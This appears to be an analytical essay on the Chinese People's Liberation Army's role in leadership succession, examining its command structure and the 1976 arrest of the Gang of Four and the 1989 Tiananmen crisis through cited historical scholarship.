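# The Chinese army's role in leadership succession crises, and how AI could change it

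## Who commands the Chinese army, and why does succession involve it?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which has about two million personnel, is an armed force that answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than the Chinese state. The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands it. The commission's chairman normally also leads the party as general secretary, and Xi Jinping has held both posts since 2012. The army has played a part in several struggles over who would rule China. The best known are those of 1976, when guards arrested the radical leaders known as the Gang of Four a month after Mao Zedong's death, and 1989, when troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. The PLA is now building artificial intelligence into its weapons and command systems, which raises the question of whether a leader will still need officers' consent.

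In a succession crisis, two leaders in Beijing could both claim to speak for the party and give the same general conflicting orders. Each might have the support of part of the Politburo, the party's ruling group of about two dozen. Under the written rules, the troops would follow whoever chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC). But such a conflict is most likely when the chairman has died, has lost his mental faculties or is himself the subject of the dispute, and the rules don't settle whom the troops should obey in those cases.

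### A party's army

The PLA exists to serve the Communist Party, while the US Army serves the United States. Asia Society's *Military* (2024), a guide to the Chinese high command, treats this difference as basic. Chinese leaders defend the arrangement publicly and forcefully. In November 2014, Xi called a conference on the army's political work at Gutian, where Mao had cemented the party's authority over the Red Army in 1929. *The New PLA Leadership* (2019), by McFadden, Fassler and Godby, recounts how propaganda around the meeting attacked the idea of a Western-style national army.

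The PLA's duty is to the party, so a dispute over who leads the party is automatically a dispute over who commands the troops. The army therefore cannot stay neutral in such a dispute the way a national army could, at least in principle.

Article 3 of the party constitution, in the English text carried by China Daily (2023), also requires every member to uphold Xi's "core position" in the party. This duty is tied to Xi by name, so it would not carry over to a successor.

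### The commission and its chairman

The CMC commands the PLA, the militia and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security. In 2017 Xi cut the CMC from eleven members to seven: a civilian chairman, two generals as vice chairmen, the defense minister, and the officers in charge of the joint staff, political work and discipline inspection. The chiefs of the navy, the air force and the Rocket Force lost their seats. Purges have since removed all but one of the six officers who served under Xi on the CMC in 2022, according to *China Monitor #3*, a bulletin from the CECC, a US congressional commission.

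China technically has two such commissions. The party's Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members, picks the party CMC right after each party congress, held every five years. The National People's Congress, the state legislature, elects a state CMC the following March. The same people sit on both, so the distinction is mostly a formality.

The state chairmanship is less of a formality for a few months every five years. Holly Snape, in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* (2026), writes that four to six months pass between the party's decision and the legislature's vote, during which a new party chairman may not yet be state chairman. If two men held the two titles and disagreed in a crisis, support could build around the one with the state title. Snape thinks Xi closed this loophole in 2017 by writing the chairman's authority into the party constitution, since until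 then only the state constitution had contained it. That closed it in doctrine, but the gap between the party's decision and the legislature's vote remains.

This authority is called the chairman responsibility system, the rule that the CMC chairman personally decides all major military matters. The commission's internal work rules are not public, but Snape cites a Chinese journal article that quotes from them. The chairman must approve troop operations and the appointment or removal of senior officers, and he must review and sign every official document issued in the commission's name. He must also approve its executive meetings and their agendas. The vice chairmen "assist" him. They may run a meeting only if he delegates it to them, and they need his approval before leaving Beijing to inspect troops.

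Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, the vice chairmen had far more authority. Xi took it back, partly through rules and partly by reorganizing the military. He broke up the four general departments that used to stand between the chairman and the troops, and he took the title of commander in chief of the joint operations center. He can now send orders to the five regional theater commands through few intermediaries. USCC's *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), from another US congressional commission, concluded that the use of military and paramilitary force was increasingly a matter of Xi's personal discretion.

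Joel Wuthnow, in *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* (2025), doubts the stronger claims about Xi's control. Xi spends roughly half a day a week in his CMC office on appointments, reportedly down to the level of group army commander. Yet he has left the PLA to police itself, without civilian auditors or discipline inspectors. Wuthnow sees this as one of the concessions Xi made to get officers to accept his reforms. Officers therefore have a good deal of say over which matters reach Xi, though he decides all those that do. Snape describes the reporting duties and inspections Xi has set up to fix this problem, but leaves open whether they work as intended.

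The rules also do not require the chairman to be the general secretary. Until 1987 the chairman had to come from the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top few leaders, but the party dropped that condition and the current constitution does not contain it. By Snape's count, different people held the two posts for over a third of the three decades before Xi, including the two years after 2002 when Jiang Zemin kept the chairmanship after handing over the party. Xi has made it doctrine that one person should hold both posts, and he took both at a single Central Committee session on October 23, 2022, as Xinhua's *Xi Jinping elected general secretary of CPC Central Committee* (2022) records. Still, a divided leadership would not have to amend the constitution to split the posts again.

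### Commissars and party committees

The party controls the army through political officers and party committees as well as through the chairman. Each service, theater command and provincial military district is headed jointly by a commander, who runs operations, and a political commissar, a uniformed officer who shares command and answers for the unit's loyalty to the party. Under the party constitution, party organizations extend down to the company level. Party committees are central to personnel decisions, which gives every ambitious officer a reason to stay on good terms with them. When the Politburo reviewed the rules for this system in November 2020, *Party meeting reviews 3 key regulations* (Zhang, 2020) called political work the "lifeline" of the army.

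The system makes a coup harder to organize because a commander who wants to move troops on his own initiative has to win over the commissar or get around him. Xi has made that harder still by rotating both officers, so commanders have typically not known their commissars for long, as Wuthnow observes.

The commissar is much less useful when the party itself splits. His job is to make sure the unit obeys the party, but he has no better way than the commander of knowing which of two factions represents it. The two men might even disagree about whether to obey an order. If they did, the unit might well do nothing, and in a crisis that lasts only hours, inaction helps whoever is already in control.

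### The forces in the capital

A succession crisis is a period of dispute over who holds, or will next hold, supreme power in the party. Its first days would depend on who has armed men within reach of Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in central Beijing, and who can give those men orders. Most of the PLA's two million people would be irrelevant at that stage.

The Central Guard is the force closest to the top leaders, and it can detain them as well as protect them. The Central Guard Regiment, known in 1976 as Unit 8341, formally belongs to the CMC's Joint Staff Department, and the PLA handles its personnel, training and logistics, according to Wikipedia's *Central Guard Regiment*. The party controls the regiment's operations through the Central Guard Bureau, whose deputy directors also lead the regiment. The bureau chooses the leaders' bodyguards and keeps the leaders under surveillance,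 according to Wikipedia's *Central Guard Bureau*. Its listed director is Zhou Hongxu, a former deputy chief of staff of the Northern Theater's ground force. He is the first director from outside the bureau, according to Chinascope's *Leadership*.

The bureau sits inside the party's General Office, which arranges the leaders' meetings, handles their papers and provides their security. Leaders who wanted to arrest their opponents have often called on the office, according to *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office*, a study of its history. Cai Qi, a close associate of Xi and already a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, took charge of the General Office in March 2023. The armed men nearest to the leadership therefore take their orders through a civilian party official, and a general who wanted to use them would have to work through that official or bypass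 him.

The Beijing Garrison guards the capital and its state institutions, runs the military police in the city, trains militia and helps law enforcement on request. Sources disagree about who commands it. China Daily (2016) reported that it takes orders from the Central Theater Command and the Beijing city government. According to the Asia Society guide, it takes operational orders from the theater command but reports administratively to army headquarters. Wikipedia's *PLA Beijing Garrison* places it directly under the CMC. The difference matters mainly in a standoff, when it would determine whether the theater commander could legitimately order the garrison out or order it to stay in barracks.

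The garrison's commander, Chen Yuan, came from the Armed Police in Shanghai, an unusual background for the job. The post had been empty for about ten months before he filled it. Chinascope's *Beijing Garrison Command Filled by Armed Police Officer Amid Leadership Shake-Up*, a digest of a Taiwanese news report of February 2026, quotes commentators who took the choice as a sign that Xi didn't want the army's own networks to control the post. They may be right, but one appointment is weak evidence of a motive.

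Heavier forces belong to the Central Theater Command, which is based in Beijing and has a main task of defending the capital. Theater commanders, unlike the service chiefs, direct operations. The Central Theater's commander is Han Shengyan, an air force officer. Xi promoted him to full general in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2025). The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* (2026) reported that he still held the command in July 2026.

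The People's Armed Police has up to a million personnel, and its work includes riot control, counterterrorism and the protection of important sites. Provincial party secretaries shared authority over it until a 2018 reorganization put it under the CMC alone. The ordinary police remained under a ministry of the State Council, China's cabinet, as Asia Society's *Security* (2024) explains. A premier or provincial leader who fell out with the CMC chairman would therefore have very little force to call on beyond the ordinary police.

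The leadership of the Armed Police has been unsettled. Its political commissar, Zhang Hongbing, had lost his seat in the legislature by January 2026, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #13* (2026). The Indian research group CCAS has since listed one Armed Police officer, Lieutenant General Cao Junzhang, among China's emerging military leaders.

No officer commands all of these forces. The guard's chain of command runs through the party's General Office, while the others' lead by various routes to the CMC. These chains meet in Xi because he is both general secretary and CMC chairman, and without him they would not meet at all.

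### If the chairmanship falls vacant

One might expect a party this attentive to rules to have a rule for that. It has not published one.

Under Article 23 of the party constitution, a full session of the Central Committee elects the general secretary, who must come from the Politburo Standing Committee. The Central Committee also decides who sits on the Central Military Commission (CMC). There is no deputy general secretary, and no clause on who acts if the post falls vacant. The Politburo convenes the Central Committee, but the general secretary convenes the Politburo. Read literally, these rules mean that if the general secretary dies, no one can convene the Politburo to start the process of replacing him. Work regulations from 2020 also let the general secretary set the Politburo's topics for discussion, according to CCP Watch. In *Mapping the power of the Party Centre* (2021), Ling Li,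 writing as linglivienna, notes that most of these arrangements date from 1982, so they are not simply a product of Xi's rule.

The surviving members would presumably just meet. Under the constitution, the Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise the Central Committee's powers between full sessions, so on a generous reading they could name a new CMC chairman that same night and leave the election of a general secretary for later. But a rival who had not been invited could call the meeting improper and would have a text to cite. A close vote would also be a problem. Under Article 17, when the two sides on a major issue are nearly equal, the party should postpone the decision and consult further. The exception is an emergency, when the majority view prevails, so somebody would have to decide whether this was one.

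The state constitution, in China Daily's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), also names no successor if the CMC chairman dies, even though the CMC, not the president, leads the armed forces. It does set out a succession for the presidency. If the president dies, the vice president takes over under Article 84, and if both offices are empty, the head of the legislature's standing committee acts as president. Only the full legislature can elect a CMC chairman, and it normally meets once a year, although its standing committee can call an extra session. The standing committee can fill the commission's other seats, but only with people the chairman nominates.

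A vice chairman of the CMC does not take over when the chairman dies. As far as outsiders know, the commission's work rules give a vice chairman only the authority the chairman delegates, and they require the chairman's signature on any document issued in the commission's name. Strictly applied, the rules that make a living chairman so powerful would leave the commission unable to issue an order without one. Much of the party's military rulebook is secret, so an unpublished provision for emergencies may exist. But a secret rule would be of limited help to an officer who had to judge over the telephone whether the caller was entitled to command.

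The army has some votes in the formal choice of a leader, but far too few to elect anyone. By custom two generals sit on the Politburo, and no serving officer has sat on its Standing Committee since 1997. Nearly all theater commanders and commissars normally have seats on the Central Committee. If the army matters more than this in a succession crisis, it is because the rules make it possible for two people to claim the same authority, and soldiers must then obey one of them or neither.

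### Instrument, veto-holder or arbiter

The Asia Society guide credits the PLA with a "decisive role" in both 1976 and 1989. "Decisive" can mean very different things, and much of the disagreement about the army's political power comes from confusing these meanings.

The army is an instrument when it carries out a choice that civilian leaders have made. For example, the Politburo might order a minister's arrest and a regiment might carry it out. The army is a veto-holder when it can stop a candidate from winning but does not pick the winner. A candidate who has the votes might withdraw, for instance, because the senior generals will not serve under him. The army is an arbiter when rival leaders both claim authority and its choice between them settles the matter. This would happen if two men issued orders as CMC chairman and the Central Theater Command's decision to obey one of them settled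 who held power.

A reader can tell which role the army played in a given crisis by asking who gave the order, which unit acted, and whether the outcome would have differed if the army had chosen otherwise. The unit matters because the party's General Office controls the Central Guard, so a detention by the Guard is weak evidence of what the generals wanted. The last question is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen, but it distinguishes power over the outcome from obedience. Troops who follow orders can change history without deciding anything, and their consent makes little difference if another unit is ready to do the same job.

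## What did the army do when the Gang of Four were arrested in 1976?

Mao Zedong died on September 9, 1976. He had chaired both the party and the CMC, and for the next four weeks nobody held either post. On October 6, armed guards detained the Gang of Four, the leaders most likely to fight over the succession, without a vote by any party body. The guards came from the Central Guard and took their orders from a party official, so the regular army did not carry out the arrests. But army veterans had backed the plot, soldiers helped seize the state broadcaster, and the Gang's supporters in Shanghai gave up a week later because they did not think they could beat the army.

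### The leadership Mao left behind

The four were Mao's widow Jiang Qing and three men who had risen to prominence in Shanghai: Zhang Chunqiao, Wang Hongwen and Yao Wenyuan. They owed their power to the Cultural Revolution, the upheaval Mao began in 1966, which drove many party veterans from office. Their name came from Mao, who had warned them not to form a "gang of four".

The Gang of Four held powerful posts. The Politburo Standing Committee had only four members left, and Zhang and Wang were two of them. Yao ran propaganda. Zhang also headed the army's General Political Department and was political commissar of both the Nanjing Military Region and the Shanghai Garrison. By title he was one of the most powerful men in the army, but he did not think he had that much power. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian, 2022), a history of the power struggles that followed the deaths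 of Stalin and Mao, reports that when he got the political department, he asked his daughter who would listen if he went there to give a talk.

The other two members of the Standing Committee were Hua Guofeng and Ye Jianying. Mao had made Hua premier and first vice chairman of the party in April 1976, which put him next in line but didn't quite make him the heir. Ye was 79, a marshal, the defense minister and a founder of the Red Army. But he no longer ran the army day to day, because in February Mao had given that job to General Chen Xilian on the grounds that Ye was ill. Ye felt well enough to work and was about to write to Mao to say so when he realized that the illness was a political pretext.

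The fifth key figure was Wang Dongxing, a former bodyguard of Mao's. He headed the party's General Office and commanded the Central Guard regiment, Unit 8341. He could therefore both prepare a room for a leaders' meeting and choose the armed men who would be waiting in it.

### How a meeting turned into an arrest

Hua moved quickly. According to an essay in China Books Review (2026), on September 11 he approached Wang Dongxing and Li Xiannian, a veteran who looked after the economy. Both offered to help remove the four and told him he needed the army's backing. Hua had very little influence in the army, but Ye had a great deal, and Li was close to Ye.

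As late as September 22, Ye apparently planned to remove the four without arresting them. He meant to wait until some time after Mao's funeral and then call an enlarged Politburo meeting to criticize them. Zhang would get a lower post and leave Beijing, while Jiang would stay on as a figurehead. This account of Ye's thinking comes from only one close colleague, but it fits with Wang Dongxing's actions on September 23, when he gave Hua written records of Mao's complaints about the four for use at a meeting.

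Hua would probably have won a vote in the Politburo. Torigian counts at least six votes for him among the members in Beijing, while the four had only their own. But the four could then have appealed to the Central Committee, where they had many more supporters. Chen Yun, a party elder, went through its membership list and concluded that victory was not guaranteed. He and Ye repeated the count several times before they decided to use force.

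The plotters had in mind a Soviet precedent from 1957, when a majority of the Presidium, the party's top body, tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev. The defense minister, Marshal Zhukov, refused to accept the decision and flew Central Committee members to Moscow in military aircraft. The larger body saved Khrushchev and threw out his opponents. Wu De, a Politburo member who favored a meeting, recalled Li Xiannian asking him in late September whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power. Wu is the only source for that conversation, but the four's side was studying the case too. In August one of their allies in Shanghai had asked for research on how Khrushchev used the army.

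Hua later gave other reasons, saying that the four had followers in every province and controlled the media, and that an open split could have led to civil war. He also insisted on arresting Jiang, though many of the others would have left her free because she was Mao's widow.

The official reason for the arrests was that the four were planning a coup, but the evidence for this is poor. Torigian follows several historians who have gone through the records and found no plan of attack. Those who planned the arrests may well have believed there was one. Marshal Nie Rongzhen passed on a warning on September 21 that Ye might end up under house arrest. Ye and Wang Dongxing used contacts in Macao to import guns for their own protection. Hua worried that Zhang's younger brother was in touch with a tank division near Beijing. Scharping (2001) goes further in *Chinas Militär in der Kulturrevolution*,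 a German study based largely on Chinese biographies and memoirs. In that account, Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin ordered a tank division into the capital and Ye canceled the order. That story is hard to reconcile with the later research, and it suited the winners, who needed to justify the arrests.

Ye meanwhile wanted the regular army to stay still while others acted against the Gang of Four. Before Mao died, Ye had spoken separately to the heads of the army, navy and air force about keeping things stable, and had told the air force's commissar to leave the hospital and return to his post. On October 5 he told Yang Chengwu, a deputy chief of the general staff, to stay by the telephone and keep control of the services and the general departments. "As long as the military has no problem, there is nothing to worry about," he said.

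### The evening of October 6

That afternoon Hua called a meeting of the Standing Committee at Huairen Hall, inside Zhongnanhai, to discuss Mao's legacy and the building of his mausoleum. A Standing Committee meeting would bring in Zhang and Wang Hongwen without any awkward witnesses, since the only other members were Hua and Ye. Yao was not a member, so he got a special invitation.

Scharping gives the fullest description of what followed. Ye drove in from the army's headquarters in the Western Hills, and on the way his driver and bodyguards counted the aircraft parked at a military airfield. In the hall, he and Hua sat on two sofas opposite the door. Someone had removed the other furniture and put up a screen across the room, and Wang Dongxing waited behind it with some of his guards. Zhang arrived first and could not find a seat. Hua stood up and read out a short arrest order, and the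 guards led Zhang away. The same thing happened to Wang Hongwen a little later. Ye sat through both arrests without speaking. The guards stopped Yao at the entrance to the building, and others went to Jiang's residence nearby.

Jiang's first reaction was to write to Hua that people claiming to act on his orders had put her in isolation. She said she did not know "whether this is a decision of the Central Committee", which had made no such decision.

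The accounts differ on details. In a short history by the 8964 Museum, all three men walk into the hall one after another, and Hua, Ye and Wang Dongxing read the decision to them together. More importantly, the main descriptions come from the winning side. Scharping relies heavily on Fan Shuo, who wrote Ye's official biography. Shan (2002), in an essay on Ye and the Cultural Revolution, warned that Fan's books mostly add detail to the approved story. Shan found that one of them attributed a poem about a trip abroad to a man who was still in political disgrace that year and could not have left the country. Details such as the sofas and the silence may be accurate, but they come to us through Ye's admirers.

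The first detailed report to get out of China passed through even more people. Onate (1978), in *Hua Kuo-feng and the Arrest of the "Gang of Four"*, traced it to a mid-ranking official in Guangdong who had heard a tape of the leaders' reports to the Politburo. He told his son, the son told a friend, and the friend told the Hong Kong newspaper *Ming Pao*.

There is little doubt that Wang Dongxing's men in the Central Guard made the arrests. The Guard's own bureau planned the operation under him. Ye took part in the preparations, though the troops were not his. When someone asked what to do if Wang Hongwen turned up with a gun, Ye said to beat him to death. Torigian gives Wang Dongxing and his forces most of the credit, and concludes that Hua could not have carried out the plan without them.

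Accounts differ on who recruited Wang Dongxing, the one indispensable participant. *Hua Guofeng and the Two Whatevers, 1977* (Caryl, 2016), an extract from the book *Strange Rebels*, describes him as an ally of the four until Hua split him off from them. In Scharping's version, General Wang Zhen, an old acquaintance, won him over on Ye's instructions.

### Newsrooms, and a vote after the fact

The four's real strength was propaganda, and the plotters moved at once to seize the media. Geng Biao, a former soldier who handled the party's foreign relations, took over the central radio station that night. Members of the Beijing Garrison helped seize radio and television. Chi Haotian, deputy political commissar of the Beijing Military Region, took charge of the *People's Daily* the next day. These are the clearest cases of regular army personnel acting for the plotters.

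The takeover looked quite different at the *Guangming Daily*, a newspaper for intellectuals. Sun Zhongfan, one of the officials sent there, mentions no soldiers at the newspaper in his oral account, *How the Guangming Daily Was Taken Over* (Sun and Sun, 2010). On the afternoon of October 7, his superior told him to come to Zhongnanhai and bring his toiletries. Wang Hongwen had recently criticized him by name, so he assumed he was going to jail, but he learned that he would help run a newspaper. The paper's editor, Mo Ai, was waiting in the same building, alone in a room so that he could not talk to the other editors. Sun showed him a handwritten note from Hua, and Mo said he would obey. Sun and a colleague then drove to the newspaper in Mo's car. They read the proofs every night, removed anything that praised the four or attacked Deng Xiaoping, and filled the gaps with articles about science.

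Sun is the only witness for most of this, although he kept a diary at the time. He also reported that the Politburo member Ji Dengkui told him in the mid-1980s how the leaders had chosen the men for the job. Hua and Ye together chose who would take over the radio broadcaster, so the army's senior figure had a say in that decision. Civilians mostly decided about the newspapers, as Ji and Li Xiannian picked most of the other men and Hua approved the final choices. Scharping writes that Geng Biao also occupied the Xinhua news agency with troops, but Sun names a different man there.

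The Politburo members in Beijing met on the night of October 6, after the four had been arrested. Wang Dongxing told them that the four had been preparing a coup and that he and the others had been forced to act first. Ye said the arrests carried out Mao's wishes. Hua had offered him the party chairmanship, but Ye proposed Hua as chairman of both the party and the CMC. The vote for Hua was unanimous, but that is weak evidence of his support because the only likely opponents were in custody.

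A joint editorial later that month in the party's newspaper and theoretical journal and the army's newspaper, *A Great Historic Victory* (1976), argued that Hua had a claim to the job because Mao had chosen him in person and had written him a note saying "with you in charge, I am at ease." This was a decent argument for promoting Hua, but it did not justify arresting two other members of the Standing Committee, whom Mao had also left in place. Mao's recorded complaints about the four added little support for the arrests, because he had also called the matter no big problem and suggested that it could wait a year or two. The Central Committee, which chose the Politburo and its Standing Committee under the party's rules, did not approve the purge until July 1977.

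### Why the Shanghai militia did not fight

The four had armed supporters only in Shanghai, where they had built up a militia as a counterweight to the PLA. Wang Hongwen discussed urban warfare with his colleagues and had them watch American films that showed it. After Mao's death the militia got more weapons. Ma Tianshui, the senior official in the city while the four were in Beijing, explained that he had feared a civil war.

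Leaders in Beijing called Ma in on October 7 and showed him the evidence. He complained that most of the material on Jiang was about her lifestyle, that there was nothing on the other three, and that the whole thing looked like a palace coup. His colleagues reacted the same way when they saw the material on October 13. One threw a document onto the table and said he had expected real bombshells.

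They did not believe the charges, they had guns, and some of them wanted to fight. Zhu Yongjia, an intellectual close to the four, thought the city could shut its ports and attract worldwide attention. At worst, he thought, it would be defeated like the Paris Commune of 1871 and inspire the next generation. Ma ended the discussion by saying, "The military is not in our hands. The militia simply cannot resist the military."

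This is the best evidence that the regular army affected the outcome. No unit had to fire on Shanghai, because the men who would have ordered resistance had already concluded that they would lose. Zhang was commissar of both the Shanghai garrison and the surrounding military region, but nobody in the room seems to have thought that these posts gave them any troops.

Other factors also discouraged resistance. The four were locked up and could not call their supporters to arms. Torigian also gives weight to party discipline, the habit among losers in a Communist party of accepting a decision rather than splitting the organization. That habit is hard to separate from fear. But Ma's own explanation was about force, and he gave it to allies before he had any reason to flatter the victors.

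The Shanghai leaders could only guess who had carried out the arrests. One thought that a few marshals or regional commanders had staged a coup. Wang Hongwen's secretary guessed better, saying it must have been Unit 8341, which obeyed Wang Dongxing. By October 27 Shanghai had a new party secretary, Su Zhenhua, the political commissar of the navy.

### Torigian's explanation

Many political scientists compare a struggle like this one to a market in which contenders offer policies and favors, a defined group of insiders picks the best offer, and the army and police enforce the result. Torigian tests that model against another in four cases, two Soviet and two Chinese. His argument is about what happens when rules are weak, meaning that they are ambiguous and no neutral party enforces them.

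If rules are weak, he reasons, winning a procedure does not give a leader much authority. People look instead at a contender's record and reputation, so rivals use damaging facts about each other's past. It also becomes unclear which body has final authority, so the contenders fight over who gets to decide instead of seeking votes within a single group. The armed forces cannot simply follow orders, because they first have to judge whose orders count. He calls the result a "knife fight with weird rules". The rules still have some effect, since winners go to great trouble to look legal and armed forces do not move against civilian leaders who are united.

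The case of the four fits the part about prestige very well. The generals judged people by what they had done before 1949, and the four had done little. When Zhang joined the Standing Committee, he told his daughter that he had founded no base area, created no unit and fought no campaign. Yao wrote in his diary, "I have no iron in my hand, just a pen." Wang Hongwen had served in the army but ended up playing the clarinet in a military band. Jiang had a better claim, as the only leader's wife to stay behind when the leadership fled its base at Yan'an in 1947, but the audience at her trial laughed when she brought this up.

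Compromising material about the four also played a part, but a less decisive one. Rumors that Jiang had betrayed the party in the 1930s followed her for decades, though they seem to have been false. Zhang had joined the party later than he claimed, and his wife had written propaganda for the Japanese after they captured and tortured her. He had people jailed for knowing about it. All this lowered the four's standing among the veterans, but Hua did not need any of it to arrest them. Mao's own criticism of the four mattered most. Ye had secretly shown it to senior commanders, one at a time, in January 1975, and Hua said after the arrests that this was what had persuaded people.

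Torigian also plays down the role of policy, which is a more contested claim. He argues that the four had no real program of their own and mostly did what they thought Mao wanted. According to the essay in China Books Review, Hua removed them because they opposed economic reform. Torigian's own evidence gives this view some support, since he quotes Hua saying, the day after the arrests, that the economy could not wait. Policy may well explain why Hua was in a hurry, but not why he won, because he never put a policy to anyone who could have rejected it.

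In a review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Shih reduces the book's argument to two factors, a leader's prestige and the ability to mobilize coercive agencies. That seems about right for 1976, although no single person had both. Hua had little of either, so he relied on Ye for prestige and on Wang Dongxing to mobilize coercive agencies.

### The Beria precedent

The closest parallel is the fall of Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet political police. Stalin died in March 1953, and in June Beria's colleagues called him to an ordinary meeting of the Presidium in the Kremlin. Army officers were hiding in a waiting room. When Georgii Malenkov, who was chairing, gave a signal, they came in and arrested Beria. Some members jumped from their seats, and Zhukov had to tell them to relax. He later said a few seemed to think he was carrying out a military coup. According to Khrushchev, the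 Presidium had not even held a formal vote.

Beria's arrest followed much the same method as the arrests in Huairen Hall. A few leaders conspired in private, used a routine meeting as a trap, and told the larger party body afterwards. They also made sure that the victim could not speak to it. Party rules gave Beria the right to be present when the Central Committee considered his case, but his colleagues kept him in a bunker under the Moscow military district's headquarters.

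The plotters against Beria could safely use only the army, because he commanded the political police, whose men could have arrested them first. Officers brought two tank divisions into Moscow, surrounded the ministry's buildings and replaced the Kremlin guards around the place where he was held. At least one marshal had refused the job, and General Moskalenko, who accepted it, spent years justifying himself. In Beijing, the palace guard was already on the side of the plotters against the Gang of Four, so the army could stay in reserve.

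Judging by that comparison, whether soldiers are indispensable depends on who controls the guards. If Wang Dongxing had stayed loyal to the four, Hua would have needed a group like Moskalenko's officers, and Ye would have had to order troops into the leadership compound against its guards. It is unclear whether the troops would have obeyed.

### Was it a coup, and whose?

Chien Liu argues in *"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited* (2016) that Hua's side usurped power by military force, while the four tried to gain it through legitimate procedures. This is the reverse of the winners' account, but Liu draws on the memoirs of the people on Hua's side who planned the arrests.

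The first half of this is hard to dispute. Ye called the arrests an exceptional method for an exceptional time and said the party would never use it again. Chen Yun accepted force only reluctantly. Hua's side avoided a proper meeting because it might have gone against them, which is a strong sign that they doubted their legal position. The best defense is that the party's rules gave no guidance on an evenly split leadership after the chairman's death, and that the Politburo and later the Central Committee did approve the arrests, though only after they had happened.

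The second half is weaker. No one has shown that the four planned a coup, and a Central Committee vote would have suited them. But they had also armed a militia for use against the army. They followed procedure where it favored them, which is roughly what Torigian's theory would predict for both sides. "Military force" is also a slightly loose description of what Hua used, because the force in the hall was a guard unit under a party official, backed by the regular military.

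Historians also disagree about who led the move against the four. Scharping sees Ye as the main strategist. In this account, General Wang Zhen first suggested removing the four in the spring of 1976, and Ye answered by pointing his thumb up and then down, meaning that Mao had to die first. Ye then assembled a coalition of old comrades. Scharping lists 39 people who took part or gave support, 19 of them military men, and finds that shared service in the revolution united them more than their current posts did. Hua joined only after Mao's death, once Ye had promised to support him as chairman.

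Torigian and Caryl give Hua more credit than Ye. Hua repeatedly told a party historian that he had raised the idea of the arrests and that Ye had then supported it. Hua is the only source for this, and he was speaking long after Deng Xiaoping had pushed him aside, when the arrests were the main achievement he had left. Wu De said two weeks after the arrests that they would have been unthinkable without Hua's rank as first vice chairman, but Hua was chairman by then, so Wu had a strong reason to credit him. The accounts that favor Ye are also open to doubt, because they appeared under leaders who did not want to build up Hua. A family memoir in the Chinese history magazine *Yanhuang Chunqiu* (2008) says the writer's father, Xiong Xianghui, brought Hua and Ye together with help from Ye's nephew and Ye's son-in-law.

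Historians will probably never settle whether Hua or Ye first raised the idea of the arrests, but what each man contributed is clearer. As the party's senior surviving official, Hua could call the meeting and read out the order, which made the arrests look like party business. Ye reportedly told Hua that it would have been difficult to proceed without Hua's approval. Ye's contribution mattered most afterwards. The historians Shi Yun and Li Danhui, whom Torigian quotes, think that Hua might just have managed to destroy the four without Ye, but could not possibly have consolidated his position without him.

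### Instrument, veto-holder or arbiter?

Hua ordered the arrests, acting with Ye and Wang Dongxing and without the authority of any party body. The Central Guard carried them out. The regular army played little part in ordering or making the arrests, though its people were used at the broadcaster and the *People's Daily*.

The army did not act as an arbiter either. The four never sent it a rival order, and no commander had to choose between two men claiming to be chairman, a choice the plotters had deliberately prevented.

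It is reasonable to say the army held a veto in 1976, although nobody tested it and the evidence is mostly what frightened men believed about the army. If Ye had refused, or had told the regional commanders on October 7 that Hua had carried out an illegal coup, the guards could still have made the arrests. But Ma Tianshui would have judged his chances very differently, and the Politburo's mood would have been very different too. Torigian thinks Hua would almost certainly not have dared to act without military support, and the warning Hua reportedly got from Li and Wang Dongxing on September 11 supports that view.

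The veto also belonged more to particular people than to the army as an organization. Ye had lost day-to-day control of the CMC eight months earlier but could still get the service chiefs to do as he asked. Zhang headed the army's political department, but the post did not help him.

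## Did the army obey in 1989, and who gained from it?

In the spring of 1989, students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing to demand political liberalization. On the night of June 3, the PLA shot its way into the city to clear them from the square, killing hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates. In the same weeks, Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary and Deng Xiaoping's presumed heir, lost his post after opposing martial law, and Jiang Zemin, the party secretary of Shanghai, replaced him.

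The army obeyed, but it took more than two weeks, and parts of it resisted. One general refused to lead his troops, one column stopped in the street and eventually went home, and retired commanders wrote letters asking for a peaceful solution. Zhao still lost power, but two of the men who had done most to enforce Deng's order in the army were also out of power by the end of 1992. Many of the officers who rose in their place came from the camp that had opposed using troops.

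### Why Deng could send troops and Zhao could not stop them

Deng was 84 and had left the Politburo Standing Committee in 1987. His highest party post was chairman of the Central Military Commission. Zhao outranked him in the party and was also the commission's first vice chairman. Yang Shangkun, the state president, ran the commission's daily business as its executive vice chairman.

Deng and Zhao disagreed about the protests. On April 26 the *People's Daily* published an editorial, in line with Deng's views, that called them turmoil planned by a tiny minority. Zhao wanted to calm the students through dialogue and legal channels, but he knew this would not work unless the party took back the editorial, which would damage Deng. Deng thought that every concession would produce another demand until the party collapsed, and he cited Hungary as proof. Another Politburo member, Li Ruihuan, also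 called for "real dialogue" on May 10, according to extracts in The New York Times' *Who Wanted Troops in the Square, Who Didn't* (2001) from *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of purported internal documents.

Deng decided on martial law at a meeting at his home on May 17. Accounts differ on how much support he had. The 8964 Museum, following the diary of the premier, Li Peng, reports that three of the Standing Committee's five members agreed, Hu Qili voiced concern and only Zhao was opposed. Li was one of the three, so he had an obvious interest in making the support look broad. Torigian (2026) writes in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that most of the committee thought martial law was a terrible idea. The count may not matter much, though. Torigian told the Chinese-language podcast bumingbai, in *唐志学:解读38军军长徐勤先庭审,他为何六四抗命?*, that Zhao later concluded martial law would have gone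 ahead even if all five had voted against it.

Deng's power came partly from the way the CMC worked. In December 1987 he said that Zhao should take on more of the army's business and decide ordinary questions after talking to Yang. Both men replied at once that Deng would still decide anything big. The arrangement gave Zhao some real influence, though it depended on Deng's support. Zhao played an important part in the decision to fight Vietnam in the Spratly Islands in early 1988.

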